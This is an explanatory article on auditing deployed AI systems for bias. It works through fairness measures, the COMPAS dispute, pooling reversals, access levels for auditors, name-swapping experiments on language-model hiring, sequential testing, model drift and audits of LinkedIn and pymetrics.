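# Auditing deployed AI systems for bias: what decision-level fairness measures miss and how to analyse whole distributions

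## What an ordinary fairness audit calculates

A fairness audit examines whether an automated system treats groups of people differently, usually groups defined by traits that discrimination law protects, such as race or sex. Employers use such systems to screen applicants, lenders to grant credit, courts to decide on bail, and city agencies to choose which buildings to inspect. Much of the present field grew out of a 2016 analysis by the American news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. ProPublica reported that the program's errors differed between black and white defendants. Most audits since then have used the same kind of calculation. They count how often each group got a given decision, or how often the decision was wrong, and compare the rates.

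### From input to decision

COMPAS illustrates the steps involved. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (Yuan and Wang, 2024) describes its input as a questionnaire on topics from family history to personal ideology, together with facts such as the defendant's age. The software uses these to produce a score between 1 and 10, which its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). A judge sees the result when deciding whether to release the defendant before trial. The true outcome, whether the defendant reoffended, is known only later.

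*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) writes the general case as a score R and a cut-off t, with a decision of 1 when R > t and 0 otherwise. Real systems often lack a fixed cut-off. A housing agency with money for 200 households ranks all applicants and helps the top 200, so its cut-off depends on who applies. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) treats this as the typical arrangement in public policy. Other systems have no cut-off because a person reads the score and then decides, a case that *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) singles out. To count decisions in such a system, an auditor has to choose a cut-off. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats every medium or high score as a flag, citing Northpointe's own guide, which describes those scores as the ones that interest supervision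 agencies.

How much of this path an auditor can see depends on who they are. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts auditors by their access. A developer's own staff can inspect the model and its training data. Outside firms that the developer trusts get documentation and controlled access, and regulators may get that or more. Academic researchers and campaign groups can usually only try inputs and look at outputs. Buyers can be auditors too. Saleiro and colleagues want a public agency to audit a system before accepting it and at intervals afterwards, since its fairness can degrade in use. ProPublica did its audit as an outsider, using the scores of 18,610 people that it got from a Florida sheriff's office through a public records request.

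Free software can do these calculations. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, calculates rates for each group from a table of scores or decisions, group labels and outcomes. IBM's AI Fairness 360 adds methods for reducing the bias it detects, and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, has similar features. Saleiro and colleagues tested Aequitas with data scientists and policymakers before its release, and both groups complained that there were too many measures and no guidance on how to relate them to the problem they were working on.

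### The standard measures on one table

Suppose a lender scores 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B by their estimated probability of repayment, and approves everyone who scores above 0.5. The figures are invented, and they assume the lender knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, which lenders rarely do.

| Score | Group A: applicants | of whom repay | Group B: applicants | of whom repay |
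|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 36 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 40 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 6 | 40 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 100 | 50 |

In the formulas below, D = 1 means approval, Y = 1 means repayment, S is the score, G is the group, and the vertical bar means "given that".

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | P(D=1 ∣ G=g) | 70/100 = 70% | 60/100 = 60% | |
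| Impact ratio | selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | 1 | 0.86 | above 0.8 |
| Demographic parity | P(D=1 ∣ G=A) = P(D=1 ∣ G=B) | 70% | 60% | 10 points apart |
| Equal opportunity | P(D=1 ∣ Y=1, G=A) = P(D=1 ∣ Y=1, G=B) | 54/60 = 90% | 42/50 = 84% | 6 points apart |
| Equalized odds | equal opportunity, and also P(D=1 ∣ Y=0, G=A) = P(D=1 ∣ Y=0, G=B) | 90%; 16/40 = 40% | 84%; 18/50 = 36% | 6 and 4 points apart |
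| Calibration | P(Y=1 ∣ S=s, G=g) = s, for every s and g | 90%, 60%, 20% | 90%, 60%, 20% | holds exactly |

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. Hardt and colleagues consider it a poor standard because a lender could meet it by approving creditworthy people in one group and uncreditworthy people in the other at the same rate. Also, when the groups repay at different rates, as they do here, a lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would fail it. They propose equalized odds instead, which requires the groups to have the same approval rate among people who would repay (the true positive rate) and the same approval rate among people who would default (the false positive rate). Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates.

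Calibration concerns the score before anyone applies a cut-off. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a version in which, for example, 60 percent of the people with a score of 0.6 should repay in each group. Yuan and Wang's version is looser, requiring only that people with the same score repay at the same rate in every group, whatever that rate is.

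The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal bodies set a threshold for the impact ratio in 1978, when they adopted the four-fifths rule in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and a higher one as no such evidence (EEOC, 2024). Group B's ratio of 0.86 would ordinarily pass. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting made the pool of applicants unusual. The rule is therefore a guide to where agencies will look, and its text does not support treating 0.8 as a line between fair and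 unfair.

### The COMPAS dispute

When two groups have different base rates (the share of each group that actually has the outcome), a score cannot be calibrated within each group and also have balanced errors across groups unless it predicts perfectly. COMPAS is the standard example. ProPublica showed that its errors were unbalanced, its defenders replied that it was calibrated, and both were largely right.

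ProPublica had two-year records for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants. By its count, 51 percent of the black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants reoffended. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45 percent of the black defendants and 23 percent of the white. Among those who did reoffend, it had given low scores to 28 percent of the black defendants and 48 percent of the white. Yet flagged defendants reoffended at similar rates in both groups, 63 percent for black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants.

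The arithmetic behind the conflict is short. Let p be the base rate, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend (the positive predictive value), and TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates. Then it follows from the definitions that

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different p, their FPRs must also differ. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2016) concluded that the error gaps in COMPAS were a direct consequence of applying an instrument free of predictive bias to groups with different rates of reoffending. But she also showed that these gaps can harm one group disproportionately wherever a high score brings a stricter penalty. ProPublica argued similarly, in its reply to Northpointe, that equal accuracy may satisfy the judges who use the score but looks very different to a defendant whom the software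 wrongly classed as a future criminal.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in assembling the dataset inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake distorts the predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, because the first covers only people who did not reoffend and the second only those who did. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds.

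The impact ratio also depends on which decision is counted as favourable. Yuan and Wang ran COMPAS through their own software, comparing black defendants with everyone else, and got a ratio of 1.81, which passes a rule that sets only a minimum of 0.8. But the formula assumes that a "positive" decision is favourable, and here it meant being flagged as a risk. If a low score is counted as the favourable decision instead, ProPublica's counts give a rate of 41 percent for black defendants and 65 percent for white defendants, an impact ratio of 0.63. Aequitas accepts only ratios between 0.8 and 1.25, so a ratio of 1.81 would fail its test.

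### Words that change meaning

People use fairness terms inconsistently. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues complain in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) that even researchers use "bias" and "unfairness" interchangeably. International technical standards define bias as any systematic difference in treatment, and fairness as treatment free of favouritism and unjust discrimination. The European Union's AI Act defines neither. "Disparate impact" is a legal claim in an American court, a ratio in Yuan and Wang's software, and the unintended harm of a penalty policy in Chouldechova's paper.

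The differences can change a result. Hardt and colleagues use "demographic parity" to mean equal selection rates, while Saleiro and colleagues use it to mean equal shares of the people selected. If group A supplies 80 of 100 applicants and group B supplies the rest, group A gets four-fifths of the places under equal rates but half under equal shares. Saleiro and colleagues also class selection rates as "distributional group metrics", although those rates use only decisions. Some authors use "decision-level" to describe the examination of individual decisions. Here, a decision-level measure is a fairness figure that an auditor computes from final decisions and averages over all the cases of a group. Of the measures in the table, only calibration falls outside that definition.

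### Three reductions

An auditor calculates a decision-level figure by converting scores into yes-or-no decisions, averaging over contexts, and pooling units, and each step loses information.

Turning scores into decisions at a cut-off discards how far each person was from the cut-off and what would have happened at a different one. In the lending example, applicants who scored 0.9 and 0.6 are all approved, and the impact ratio is 0.86. If the lender raises the cut-off to 0.7, group A gets 40 approvals and group B gets 20, although nobody's score has changed. The ratio falls to 0.5, and the equal-opportunity gap grows from 6 points to 24. ProPublica found the same effect in real data. When medium and high scores both counted as flags, COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants at about twice the rate of white defendants. When only high scores counted, it wrongly flagged them at three times the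 rate. As Hardt and colleagues point out, a score that satisfies equalized odds does so at every cut-off, but a system that passes at one cut-off may still fail at another. Even so, *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* finds that research on risk scores has mostly examined the decisions made at a fixed cut-off, with calibration as the one notable exception.

Averaging over contexts discards the variation between them. Context means everything in an input apart from the person's group and relevant merits, such as the wording of a request, the task, the order of the options and the amount of detail. It varies little for a credit model that reads the same twenty fields for everyone, but a great deal for a language model that ranks CVs or answers customers. Vadlamani and colleagues note that teachers and programmers put the same model to vastly different uses, which makes any single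 figure across all tasks hard to interpret. If such a system favours group A by ten points under one wording of a job advertisement and group B by ten points under another, with equal traffic for each, the average gap is zero even though every applicant faced a ten-point gap. Averaging also hides rare extremes, since one grossly abusive reply in two thousand barely changes the mean.

Pooling discards the place where a difference arose. Take an employer with two vacancies:

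| | Group A: hired / applied | Group B: hired / applied | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 16 / 20 = 80% | 48 / 80 = 60% | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 32 / 80 = 40% | 5 / 20 = 25% | 0.63 |
| Pooled | 48 / 100 = 48% | 53 / 100 = 53% | 1 |

Group B fails the four-fifths rule at both jobs but has the higher selection rate overall, because most of its members applied for the job that was easier to get. The same reversal can happen when results are combined across the stages of one hiring process, or across the many employers that buy assessments from a vendor such as pymetrics. The Uniform Guidelines start with the total selection process for a job. If that process shows no adverse impact, the agencies will not, in usual circumstances, expect an employer to evaluate the separate components, according to the EEOC's text.

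### Why auditors use these measures anyway

People experience a system through its decisions. An applicant gets the loan or does not, and a difference in scores that never changes a decision may have harmed nobody. Decision rates are also easy to compare. A judge or a personnel manager can understand that one group's rate was 63 percent of another's without any training in statistics, but would probably need some to understand most comparisons of two distributions.

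The law is another reason, though it is currently unsettled. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main American statute on discrimination at work, a disparate-impact case begins with proof that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group, and selection rates are the natural evidence. New York City's Local Law 144 likewise requires employers to publish impact ratios for automated hiring tools. But the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from June 2026, holds the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional on the grounds that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. The opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*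 (2026) advises.

Other agencies have nevertheless acted on it. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring rules. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected that the rescission would be final in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027, but it would not bind other agencies that apply the Guidelines. Rescission would end 0.8's official status at the EEOC. The disparate-impact provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991 would remain, and with it the need to compare how groups fare under a practice.

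The most practical reason for using these measures is that they require little data. Selection rates need only decisions and group labels, and error rates also need true outcomes. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they ignore what the input features mean and how the model works. Often nothing else is possible when the model and its training data are private. They argue that going further requires subjective interpretation or causal assumptions about particular features. However, two situations with different causes can produce identical statistics even when most people would think only one of them fair, and no oblivious test can distinguish them. Comparing whole distributions of scores has the same limit if the auditor has only scores, groups and outcomes, because the test is still oblivious.

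## Getting evidence from a system you did not build

An employer that buys a screening tool usually gets an off-the-shelf system, a ready-made model or chain of models whose inner workings the employer does not control. An audit of such a system is post-hoc, meaning that the auditor examines its inputs and outputs but cannot retrain it. The first step is therefore to find out which inputs and outputs are available.

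### Four kinds of access

The simplest evidence is a decision log, a record of who applied and what the system decided. Once the log has group labels, an auditor can use it to calculate an impact ratio. If it also includes scores, the auditor can compare the full distribution of scores between groups and recalculate every rate at other cut-offs. Vendors and their customers hold these logs, so outsiders need a public records request, as ProPublica made for COMPAS, or an agreement with the vendor, which is how researchers got data from pymetrics.

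An auditor who can only query a system gets no data on past applicants, but can invent cases, change one detail at a time and repeat the same request. With the model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model, the auditor can do all of this on their own computers with no cap on queries. They can also read the logits, the raw values that a model computes before converting them into probabilities. But the weights are only part of a deployed system. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists system prompts, safety classifiers, retrieval and routing among the parts that a provider can change while the weights stay the same. An auditor who downloads the open model inside a vendor's product may be testing something that behaves differently from the product.

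| Access | Pooled rates | Score distributions | Contextual volatility | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision log | Yes, with group labels | No | Only between contexts that the log records, and only in decision rates | Rare decisions only, if the log is long |
| Log with scores | Yes, with group labels | Yes | Only between contexts that the log records | Yes, if each group has enough cases |
| Interface open to queries | Yes, but for the auditor's cases, which may not resemble real ones | If the interface returns scores or ratings | Yes, by changing the context on purpose | Yes, at the cost of many queries |
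| Model weights | As for an interface | Yes, including logits | Yes | Yes, limited only by computing power |

An auditor with both a log and an interface is in the best position, because they can alter real cases and run them again.

### Real cases and altered cases

An observational audit measures how each group fared in the cases the system actually handled, but a difference between groups may come from the system, from differences in merit, or from both. An experimental audit uses paired tests, in which the auditor runs the same case twice and changes only the group signal, such as the name on a résumé. Because merit is the same in both runs, any consistent difference must come from the signal.

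Social scientists have tested human decision-makers this way for at least fifty years. They call the method a correspondence experiment because the decision-maker sees only written material. But it tests only the signal the researcher changed. A tool that marked down career breaks could hurt many women and still give Emily and Ryan identical ratings for identical résumés.

### The Texas school district

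Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, ran both designs on the same applicants. Through a public records request, they obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs at a large Texas school district and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. Of these applicants, 67 percent were women, and 45 percent were Black, 39 percent White and 10 percent Hispanic. As far as the researchers knew, the district did not use an algorithm, so they built a plausible one. They gave a language model the job description and each candidate's résumé and interview transcript. The model summarized the candidate and then gave ratings from 1 to 5, the last on whether to hire.

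They began with the observational audit, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and counting any rating at or above a cut-off as a selection. With the cut-off at 5, women were selected at a higher rate than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants at a higher rate than White applicants. At 4, White applicants had the higher rate and the gender gap almost vanished. At 3, the rates were nearly equal across all groups.

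These impact ratios were too imprecise to support a conclusion, largely because the sample was small. Of the 801 applicants, about 80 (10 percent) were Hispanic and about 312 were White. Even if 20 percent of each group would get the top rating in the long run, chance alone could produce a ratio anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.6. A larger sample would have narrowed that range but not solved the other problem, that the women and minority applicants may have been better qualified.

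For the experiment, the researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of two genders and four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). They replaced names, titles and pronouns, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. They took twenty pairs of first and last names for each group from North Carolina's voter file. The applicant's college can also signal race, so they replaced it with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random. As a check, they asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and the answers matched the intended identity more than 90 percent of the time in most cases.

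The models rated the female versions moderately higher than the male ones. They also generally rated the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the White ones, though these gaps were smaller in the models from Mistral, a French developer. The researchers measured the gaps in standard deviations of the ratings, and their chart of the estimates runs only from about −0.1 to 0.2. The 2024 paper covered eight models. The version published a year later, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), reached the same conclusion, and its supplemental material covers 11 models and translates the gaps into hiring rates. The differences in hiring rates are a few percentage points and are largest at the highest cut-offs. A difference of that size also affects the impact ratio most at those cut-offs, where hiring rates are low. Rates of 10 and 13 percent give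 a ratio of 0.77, compared with 0.95 for rates of 60 and 63 percent.

The experiment could detect such small gaps because every applicant appeared in every group, so differences in merit cancelled out. The remaining variation came mostly from the models' inconsistency, which was about half a point when they rated the same application again. With 1,602 versions for each race, this inconsistency would typically shift the difference between two races by only about 0.02 points.

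Gaebler and colleagues then varied the set-up for GPT-3.5. They reworded the prompt four times, left out the interviews, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, and moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. The pattern persisted in every variation. They suspect that it comes from post-training, the stage when developers try to correct a model's biases, but they did not test this.

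Removing names and pronouns from the real applications barely changed the impact ratios. Race and gender were still easy to predict from what remained. A system that never sees names would score perfectly on a name-swapping test, even if it penalised people for other traits associated with their group.

### How much the artificial input matters

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) paired fictitious applicants for real American job postings and asked 14 models for a yes or no on each applicant. One model, a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, returned a yes for only the White-sounding name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and for only the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap was 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. The newer models had either no significant gap or one in favour of Black-sounding names, of up to 3.01 points.

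An auditor can learn more from the individual pairs than from the average gap. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent, but most of those differences cancelled out in the average. Some of the differences probably had nothing to do with race, since any change of name can change the answer in a borderline case. The auditor can estimate how many by also pairing two names from the same group.

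GPT-3.5 favoured White-sounding names here and minority candidates in the Texas study. The two teams used different versions of the model, gave it different material (a short profile against a full application) and asked for different outputs, and any of these differences could explain the conflict. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of output and cue strongly affects the result. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, playing either an ordinary or a senior recruiter, to estimate a salary. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1 to 3 percent higher for the male version, although Gao and colleagues had found that most recent models favour women when deciding whom to call.

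But the male and female versions also differed in descriptive wording, such as "decisive" against "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same wording, the name, title and pronouns still raised the male estimate in three of four models in the ordinary role, but in only one of four in the senior role. Some of the racial cues also failed. Models recognised the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the White versions only 8 percent of the time, usually answering that they could not tell. An auditor should check whether models recognise the racial cues before interpreting a racial gap, or the lack of one.

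### Missing group labels

A paired test needs no demographic records because the auditor assigns the group, but an observational audit does, and they are often missing. Only about 6 percent of LinkedIn's American members have told the company their race or ethnicity. Gaebler and colleagues had people code race and gender from the interview videos. On a sample of 50 applicants, two coders agreed on gender 98 percent of the time and on race 90 percent. Larger audits usually infer group from names, sometimes combined with addresses.

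Wrong labels tend to shrink the measured gap between groups. Suppose that 5 percent of the people labelled as women are men and 5 percent of those labelled as men are women. If these errors are unrelated to the decisions, a true gap of 10 points will be measured as 9. If they are related, the measured gap can be wrong in either direction. This could happen if the method misclassifies names from one immigrant community whose members the system also treats differently. Agreement between coders does not rule this out, since both may make the same mistake.

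### Queries from the wrong population

An auditor who invents cases must guess what real applicants are like. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a wrong guess. They trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and calculated the gap between men and women in the rate of positive predictions. The gap was 0.01 for Californians. When they tested the same model on people from other states, the estimate was off by 0.13 on average, and data from six of those states would have led an auditor to the wrong verdict.

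They also proved that the error can be as large as the mismatch between the two populations. For example, a model might treat men and women alike unless a certain box is ticked, in which case it approves only men. If no real applicant ticks the box but 20 percent of the auditor's invented applicants do, the auditor will report a 20-point gap in approval rates when the real gap is zero. More queries of the same kind will make the estimate more precise but will not correct this error.

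Their remedy, also called P2NIA, has the platform supply the data. The auditor names the group and the number of cases. The platform runs its model on its own records, then adds noise to them or generates synthetic records, so that the released data reveal little about any one person. In their tests this gave much better estimates than queries whose every attribute was filled in at random, though few auditors would choose queries that way. The main tests also used a weak privacy setting, and accuracy fell when they strengthened it. More fundamentally, the firm under audit picks the records, runs the model and prepares the data, and nothing in the scheme stops it from leaving out unfavourable cases, so the auditor should draw the sample instead.

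### Testing with few queries

Queries cost money, and providers may limit them or forbid them. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine major AI providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside testing. One response is to choose the most informative queries, as Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues do in *Audit Me If You Can* (2026). Another is sequential testing, in which the auditor checks the evidence after every query and stops once it is strong enough. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, set out a procedure for two groups:

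1. Choose a tolerance, δ. They use 0.05, so selection rates may differ by up to 5 points.
2. Shuffle a pool of test cases, submit one, and record the person's group and the decision.
3. Find the pair of selection rates that best explains the decisions so far, first among pairs more than δ apart and then among pairs within δ. Calculate how probable the decisions would be under each, and take the logarithm of the ratio:

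   Λ = log (best probability with a gap above δ ÷ best probability with a gap of δ or less)

4. If Λ reaches 2.77, declare a violation. If it falls to −1.56, declare compliance. Otherwise submit the next case.
5. If the pool runs out, or the budget of 4,000 queries does, declare the audit inconclusive.

The upper boundary is log(0.8 ÷ 0.05), or about 2.77, so the best explanation with a violation must fit 16 times as well as the best one without a violation. Suppose that after 400 queries a system has approved 100 of 200 people in group A and 70 of 200 in group B. The observed gap is 15 points, but Λ is only about 2.06, because rates of roughly 45 and 40 percent could still have produced these decisions. The auditor continues, and if the approval rates stay the same, Λ passes the boundary after about 540 queries in total.

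Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried the procedure on models that predict income from two census datasets, comparing men and women. They ran each audit 20 times, with access to decisions, scores or logits. The table gives the average number of queries and the usual verdict for one of their models on each dataset.

| Data and measure | True gap | Decisions | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, selection rate | 9.2 points | 2,349, violation | 2,157, violation | 708, violation |
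| Adult, selection rate | 17.2 points | 191, violation | 94, violation | 77, violation |
| California, equal opportunity | 2.0 points | 2,711, compliant | 1,060, compliant | 3,329, inconclusive |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 2,751, inconclusive | 2,757, inconclusive | 2,512, inconclusive |

Large gaps take few queries to detect, but gaps near the tolerance may take more queries than the auditor has. Scores and logits helped with selection rates but were unreliable for equal opportunity. Using scores also changes what the test measures. It compares the groups' average scores, and two groups with the same average can have different shares above the cut-off.

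Across all 160 audits that used decisions alone, the procedure reached the right verdict 111 times, the wrong verdict twice and no verdict 47 times. A conventional test that used the whole budget was right 158 times. Sequential testing therefore suits a first screening, where an inconclusive result can lead to a larger audit. The researchers do not claim exact error rates for their boundaries.

### Systems that change after the audit

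An audit describes a system on the day of the test. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. Of four models tested in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and one was no longer available by the same route. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. This preference appeared in every model and every round. An old audit may therefore still be right about the direction of a bias even when its figures are out of date. New York's Local Law 144 lets employers rely on an audit for up to a year, which is longer than any notice Facchini found providers promising to give before changing or retiring a model.

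Some model changes are hard to notice because many providers offer an alias, a general name that points to the version they currently recommend. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has kept the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while moving it through several versions. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine providers they studied also offer dated or numbered versions, but none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one it evaluated.

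An auditor should use a dated version of the model if one exists, record it with every response, and keep a fixed set of cases to rerun later. Some interfaces also return log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to choose each word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a way to detect changes as small as a single step of further training by using these probabilities. But only 23 percent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, provided them.

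### LinkedIn from the outside

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2026) audited a system that ranks candidates for recruiters, without access to its scores or logs and without telling LinkedIn. The full product is for established companies and costs thousands of dollars a year, so the researchers used Recruiter Lite, which costs $170 a month after a free trial. They could view 2,000 candidates a day and only the first 1,000 results of any search, and could not see people too distant from the account holder's network. They ran 78 queries and collected rankings of about 26,000 people. They inferred gender from first names, and a manual check of 5,700 profiles agreed with 95 percent of their labels.

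They had no way to judge who deserved a high rank. Instead they used a standard that LinkedIn itself had published in 2019, which is that each group's share of the top results should match its share of everyone the search returns. Checking this requires the complete list, so they narrowed some searches until fewer than 1,000 people qualified. They then calculated LinkedIn's own measure for the first k results:

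Skew@k = log (group's share of the first k results ÷ group's share of the whole list)

If women are 40 percent of the list but only 5 of the first 25 results, their skew is log(0.2 ÷ 0.4), or −0.69. LinkedIn had reported that the worst-off group's average skew in the first 100 results was −0.011, close to perfect balance, after it began adjusting its rankings. In the 12 searches with almost no hidden candidates, Behzad and colleagues found significantly worse figures at each of the first four pages, and women were consistently the worst-off group. Some skew near the top is unavoidable because a group's share of three places can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. The shortfall remained after they allowed for this.

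Women were under-represented in the first 25 results of nearly every search, but the difference had mostly disappeared by rank 100. An average over the whole list would have hidden this gap, which matters because recruiters start at the top. The researchers repeated searches over five days and found that women dropped out of the first 25 and first 50 places more often than men, by about 7 percentage points.

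The audit could not establish why, because LinkedIn's ranking combines estimates of how qualified people are and how likely they are to reply to a recruiter, and the researchers saw neither estimate. They also could not tell whether a candidate who disappeared from the results had found a job or moved down the list.

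## Choosing the unit: by job, by stage or pooled

An auditor who has a system's records must next choose the unit of analysis, which is the set of cases to count together when comparing outcomes. The unit might be one job, one stage of a hiring process, or all of a vendor's customers pooled. This choice can change whether the same records pass the four-fifths rule.

### How opposite gaps cancel out

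Suppose a vendor screens White and Black applicants for two jobs:

| | White: recommended / applied | Black: recommended / applied | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 120 / 200 = 60% | 40 / 100 = 40% | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 50 / 100 = 50% | 120 / 200 = 60% | 1 |
| Pooled | 170 / 300 = 57% | 160 / 300 = 53% | 0.94 |

To see whether chance could explain the gap at job 1, an auditor can divide it by the amount that chance alone would typically produce. The result is a z-score:

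z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. For job 1 the z-score is 0.20 / 0.061, or about 3.3. Auditors conventionally treat 1.96 or more as statistically significant. The pooled gap has a z-score of 0.8, so an auditor who looked only at the bottom row would see no reason to investigate.

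In the earlier example of an employer with two vacancies, group B did worse at both jobs, and the pooled figure was misleading only because the groups had applied for the two jobs in different proportions. Here the pooled figure would be misleading even if equal numbers from each group had applied for each job. The pooled rates would be 55 and 50 percent, a ratio of 0.91, because the gap at job 2 is in the opposite direction and offsets half of the gap at job 1.

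The disparities offset each other only in the pooled figures. A Black applicant who lost out on job 1 gains nothing when the vendor recommends another Black applicant for job 2. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but whose overall recommendation rates for men and women could be equal.

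American guidance uses the job as the unit of analysis. Bommasani and colleagues cite the record-keeping section of the Uniform Guidelines and note that the guidance was meant to identify discrimination by a single employer. Because an average over all of a vendor's customers doesn't describe any single employer's decisions, they call pooling an improper, or at least incomplete, reading of the guidance. However, New York City's guidance on Local Law 144 appears to let vendors pool data this way.

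### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues could measure how much this matters using records from the vendor pymetrics. The records cover 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Their agreement with pymetrics let the company remove confidential information from the paper but gave it no veto over the findings.

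Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. To build a model for a job, pymetrics takes the game results of at least 50 people who already do that job at the client and trains the model to distinguish them from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 means "recommend". Applicants who score below 0.5 are marked "do not recommend", which in high-volume hiring usually ends the application. On average, the models marked 41.8 percent of applications "do not recommend".

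The pooled figures look unremarkable. The models recommended 58.3 percent of applications from White people and 52.5 percent of those from Black people, an impact ratio of 0.90. The ratios for Asian and Hispanic applicants were also above 0.8.

The researchers then tested each position separately:

1. Keep the position only if at least 30 of its applicants stated their race.
2. Calculate each racial group's impact ratio at that position.
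3. Count the position as having an adverse impact on a group if the ratio is below 0.8 and the z-score is at least 1.96.
4. Correct for the hundreds of tests involved, so that on average no more than about 5 percent of the flagged positions should be false alarms.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Flagged before correction | Flagged after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to flagged positions |
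|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The team could test only 772 positions, and 10.62 percent of those had an adverse impact on Black applicants. The rate among the other 974 might be higher or lower. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications, or 25.87 percent of their total, to the flagged positions, and 30.7 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, wrongly gives the first percentage, rounded to 26, as a share of applicants.

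### How large the gaps were

A count of flagged positions treats a ratio of 0.79 the same as a ratio of 0.4. The researchers therefore also calculated a shortfall, the number of extra recommendations a group would have received at the flagged positions if the models had recommended it as often as the most successful group there. For one position,

shortfall = group's applications × (highest group's selection rate − group's selection rate).

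At job 1 in the example above, this is 100 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 20 applications. Across the pymetrics data, the total was 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people. These would have been extra recommendations rather than extra jobs, since employers would still have had the same number of vacancies.

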